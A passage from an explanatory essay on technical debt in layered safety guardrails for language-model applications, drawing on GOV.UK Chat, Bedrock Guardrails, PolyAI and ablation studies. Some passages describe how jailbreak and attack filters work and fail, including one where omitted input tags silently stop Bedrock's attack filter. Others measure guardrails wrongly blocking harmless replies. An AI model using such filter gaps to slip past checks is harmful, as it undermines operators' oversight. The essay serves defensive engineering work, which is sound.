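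Debt also builds up in configuration, meaning the thresholds, lists and switches that control a system. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought and may not test it, although a mature system can have more lines of configuration than of code. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) used a filter with settings called "mild" and "strict". The mild setting blocked a reply if its estimated probability of harm was at least 50%, and the strict setting only if it was at least 80%. A developer who switched to "strict" after an incident would have blocked fewer replies and seen no error message.

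Leftover code can be dangerous too. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### A filter tuned to an old model

In an invented example, the garden shop's developer finds that the assistant sometimes recommends unsafe amounts of insecticide. In those replies the model nearly always leaves out its usual safety warning, so the developer adds an output filter that blocks any reply giving an amount without a warning.

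The vendor then updates the model. The new version makes half as many unsafe recommendations, but the ones it does make usually include a warning. It also stops adding routine warnings to harmless advice about grass seed and fertilizer.

| Per 10,000 replies | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies the model writes | 200 | 100 |
| Unsafe replies the filter catches | 180 | 30 |
| Unsafe replies customers receive | 20 | 70 |
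| Good replies the filter blocks | 98 | 495 |

The new model is safer by itself, but customers now get more than three times as many unsafe replies and five times as many wrong blocks. Testing the model and the filter separately wouldn't reveal this. The vendor's tests correctly show a safer model. The developer tests the filter on saved replies from the old model, so it still catches 90% of the unsafe ones.

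Removing the filter would let all 100 unsafe replies through. The developer might keep the old model, which is the deadlock Sculley and colleagues describe, or add another check to release the good replies, which would lengthen the cascade. Retuning the filter on the new model's replies would be better, but someone first has to notice the problem. Sculley and colleagues recommend monitoring a live system for sudden shifts in its predictions. Here the share of blocked replies would have jumped from 2.8% to 5.3% on the day of the update.

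### GOV.UK Chat's first output check

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using guidance from the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, has published many of its design decisions, so outsiders can follow how its guardrails developed.

GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) records the team's decision in July of that year to have a language model check each answer. During preparations for a live pilot, testers had exposed problems that the team didn't believe it could fix by rewording the prompt. The team considered three designs for the checker: a separate model call for each rule, one call that combined all the rules, or a model specially trained for the task.

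With a separate model call for each rule, the Government Digital Service (GDS) could see which rule an answer had broken and choose a different model for each check. One combined call would be cheaper and faster but less transparent, and such a complicated prompt might fail. Training a specialised model would require a large set of examples and further training later.

GDS chose the combined call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had been accurate in tests and left enough time to test the whole service before the pilot. This is sensible technical debt, because GDS had a good reason for the shortcut and wrote down what it was putting off. The team hadn't worked out whether the order of the rules mattered. It also had yet to measure how often the guardrails blocked something they shouldn't have, which could make the chatbot much less useful. It was willing to accept misses temporarily because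 the pilot was closed to the general public.

### Later changes to the chatbot

GDS strengthened its checks again before the pilot began in November, according to its *GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Two months later it made most of the chatbot's code public but moved the prompts and sensitive settings to a private repository. According to its *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), GDS did this because tests had shown that access to the prompts would greatly help an attacker, and because the prompts included inflammatory examples of what the chatbot should not say.

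Splitting the project across two repositories protected the guardrails but made them harder to maintain. GDS expected that engineers would find the prompts harder to edit and test, and that it would need a process to keep the repositories in sync. It also had to erase part of the project's change history, which later engineers might use to find out why a rule exists.

Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that GOV.UK Chat also changed models, moving from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude. GDS now has engineers investigate guardrail problems with Anthropic's tools, so the checks appear to have moved too. If so, the 2024 tests that supported the combined call were run on a model that no longer does the checking.

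At first, GDS called Claude through an interface that Amazon offers for many companies' models. Sculley and colleagues recommend common interfaces like this because they make it easier to change suppliers. But GDS's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) reports that the interface didn't support or document some of Claude's features, and that engineers often had to consult two companies' manuals. GDS switched to Anthropic's own toolkit that July. The switch reduced the technical debt from using the common interface but probably added some, since more of the code now relies on one supplier.

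By October 2025, the chatbot had several layers of guardrails. GDS's public record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes a program that rejects any question containing text that matches the usual patterns of phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. This protects people who share too much, but it would also stop someone from asking whether a phone number in a suspicious text message belongs to the tax office. If personal data gets past this program, the output check is supposed to catch it in the answer.

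A language model also sorts questions by type, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that this routing helps people ask clearer questions, keeps the chatbot from answering harmful or irrelevant ones, and gives users a useful next step when it can't help. The output check also looks for advice. To let the chatbot give some kinds of advice, GDS would have to change both layers, or the output check would block answers to questions that the routing had let through.

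One call still checks each answer against the output rules. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, which describes the system as of April 2026, the call now returns the numbers of the rules that the answer broke, and the software translates them into names. This gives GDS some of the transparency of separate calls while using only one. A separate check looks in the user's question for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply.

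### What the pilots showed

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the checks stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in two pilots with about 26,500 questions. That count can include only the attempts that GDS recognized.

There is less evidence on wrong blocks. After the first pilot, GDS found that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how a user had phrased the question, so GDS made it ask for clarification. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS doesn't break down the other 12% by cause, so they could be due to poor search results, the routing or the guardrails. In 2024 the team set out to measure wrong blocks, and counting them by layer would complete that task.

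The work left by the 2024 shortcut may also have grown. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. The team would like to show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its guardrails, because a check that needs the whole answer can't approve the first sentence on its own. The team expects the redesign to be substantial work. This work comes from checking finished answers rather than from combining the rules, since separate calls would have had the same problem if they also waited for the full answer.

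GDS should limit new debt through its policy of not making fixes aimed at particular questions. The chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages, and every improvement has to work across all of them. Facebook's rulebook, by contrast, grew through fixes for particular cases. GDS also tests both the parts and the whole system, and aims for each change to improve at least one of six measures, such as accuracy, without making another worse. However, GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced GOV.UK Chat's official launch in the GOV.UK app in May, so GDS hasn't yet had to keep to this policy through years of incidents.

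### Guardrails owned by several organizations

GDS controls its own prompts and checks, Anthropic controls Claude's training, and Amazon runs the model on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. Cloud companies also offer filters, which can mistake a developer's system prompt for an attack. An attack filter looks for text meant to give the model a new role or new rules, and a system prompt does this legitimately. If the filter receives the system prompt and the user's message as one block of text, it may flag the system prompt.

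Prompts that contain inflammatory examples, as GDS's do, would be especially likely to trigger a cloud company's content filter. This risk is only hypothetical for GOV.UK Chat, because the published design relies on the team's own checks.

According to Amazon's documentation, developers who use Bedrock Guardrails, a set of optional filters, should put tags around the user's input so that the attack filter examines only that part. But if a developer uses Bedrock's basic method of calling a model and leaves out the tags, the filter doesn't look for attacks at all. If someone then accidentally removes the tags while tidying a prompt, the filter can no longer block harmless text by mistake, which users would report, but it also stops catching attacks, which will probably go unnoticed.

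Developers have even less control when they can't read the other company's rules. PolyAI, which provides AI agents for customer service, applies five guardrails to every conversation by default. Its customers can switch each one off but can't see or edit the prompts behind them. One guardrail blocks attempts to override the agent's behavior or make it impersonate a different AI. If it conflicted with a customer's own instructions, the customer would have to discover the conflict by testing, because they couldn't compare the two texts as Mason did with Claude Code's prompt. PolyAI could also change its prompt at any time.

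### Admitted shortcuts in language-model software

Two studies have measured technical debt in software built on language models, though neither examined guardrails separately. Both looked for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as a note to fix something properly later.

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 projects built on language models with 159 older machine learning projects and 159 ordinary software projects. In both kinds of machine learning project, developers admitted to technical debt in about 4% of code comments. The language-model projects typically stayed free of these admissions for longer, 492 days compared with 204, but then accumulated them quickly.

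The earliest shortcuts were the least likely to be removed. Programmers in the language-model projects eventually removed 49.1% of all comments describing shortcuts, but only 4.2% of those that were the first added to their file. A comment can remain after the problem it describes is fixed, but the pattern resembles that of the old filters on Reddit.

The researchers also read 377 comments that their software had identified as admissions of technical debt. They found that 166 were not, so the 4% figures are rough. Of the 143 they could classify, about 16 concerned dependence on a particular model, and nine were workarounds for problems in the model or the software around it. The garden shop's filter would belong in one of these two groups.

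*PromptDebt* (2025) examined 93,142 Python files and found that prompt configuration was the main source of debt specific to language models. Prompts based on written instructions accounted for 37.7%, often because the instructions were unclear, and prompts based on a few examples accounted for 17.7%. Safety rules in a system prompt are also written instructions, so they may well have the same problem.

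### Testing the stack with one layer removed

Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing a model with each input removed in turn. Some inputs become redundant when better ones are added, and others are added in a bundle that engineers tested only as a whole. Guardrails accumulate in both ways. Testing a stack of n layers this way takes n + 1 tests, one with every layer in place and one for each layer removed. Ten layers would need 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

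Developers have already used this remedy on guardrails. OpenAI tested its image generator with and without the chat model's refusals, and Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt to find the one that had made its coding worse. Abdulkadir's results allow a fuller comparison. The study added four safety instructions to Mistral-7B, a small open model, and a classifier that replaced suspicious replies with a refusal. The table shows how many final replies the classifier labeled harmful, out of 50 prompts of each kind, with the filter set to 50%.

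| Guardrails in place | Malware prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four instructions and the filter | 20 | 45 | 11 |
| Without the filter | 25 | 48 | 16 |
| Without the general jailbreak instruction | 22 | 45 | 11 |
| Without the role-play instruction | 24 | 45 | 12 |
| Without the general malware ban | 21 | 45 | 8 |
| Without the detailed malware instruction | 22 | 44 | 11 |
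| Without any of the instructions | 22 | 45 | 11 |

The filter appears to have contributed the most and the instructions very little. Deleting all four instructions changed the result for only two malware prompts. Abdulkadir concludes that combining instructions with the filter gives better results on harmless prompts than the filter alone, and cites the full set as an example, but the filter alone did as well as the full set. Differences of two or three prompts could easily be due to chance.

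The grading is a bigger problem. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the same classifier both filtered and judged the replies, so its blind spots affected both steps. The results suggest a worse problem, that the classifier counted the filter's own refusals as harmful. With the filter on, any reply that scored 50% or more became a refusal. If the grading used the same threshold, those refusals were the only replies the classifier could still call harmful. It reads the prompt together with the reply, so it may have been reacting to the prompt. That would explain why the jailbreak column hardly changes, and would mean that many of the 45 "successful" attacks failed.

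The removal test is still a good method, but it needs an independent judge and a separate count of harmless requests that the stack refuses.

### Tuning prompts and filters together

Joint tuning treats the whole stack as one set of adjustable parts. Instead of choosing the best prompt and then the best filter threshold, a developer scores complete combinations. Abdulkadir used this score, where lower is better:

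score = 0.4M + 0.4J + 0.1H + 0.1T.

M, J and H are the shares of malware, jailbreak and harmless prompts whose replies the classifier labeled harmful, and T is a measure of response time. A program called Optuna searched for good combinations, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

Optuna tried 24 combinations on 10 prompts of each kind, which took 720 replies, compared with 7,200 for all 48 combinations on the full sets. It found settings about as good as the best from the complete search in roughly an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir then retested the five best on all 150 prompts, which added 750 replies and brought the total to about a fifth of the number in the complete search.

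A fast search would be useful after a model update, when a developer has to retune everything. But this search optimized a questionable target. If the filter replaces a good answer with a refusal and the classifier accepts the refusal, H falls, so a wrong block can improve the score. With 10 prompts of each kind, a single prompt changes a rate by 10 percentage points. In the Jev experiment, the advantage of adjusting several thresholds together disappeared on new prompts. Researchers have shown that joint tuning of guardrails can be fast, but not that it gives users a better product.

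### Remedies borrowed from software engineering

A written reason for each rule would help a later developer decide whether to keep it. The UK government's *Architectural decision record framework* encourages teams to record significant design decisions. An engineer who wonders why GOV.UK Chat has one combined output check can learn from the GDS records that a pilot deadline was part of the reason. That deadline has passed, so the choice is worth reconsidering. For a single rule, a useful record would also name the incident that prompted the rule, the model version at the time and a test that would show when the rule is no longer necessary.

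Nobody appears to have tested this borrowed remedy by comparing guardrail stacks that have such records with stacks that don't, and GDS hasn't shown that its records led it to remove anything. Records also need upkeep. GDS's website now warns that two of the decisions described here, on the private prompts and on Anthropic's toolkit, may be out of date.

Developers can also freeze the model version. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed copy of any input that another team might change, and in October 2025 GDS listed a specific dated version of Claude Sonnet 4 for its chatbot. The garden shop could have done the same and tested its filter before accepting the update. Until developers update, however, they miss the vendor's improvements, including safety improvements.

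Sculley and colleagues also want teams to reward engineers for deleting things as much as for making a system more accurate. This may be the hardest advice to follow for guardrails, because engineers, like Reddit's moderators, get little credit for deleting an old rule.
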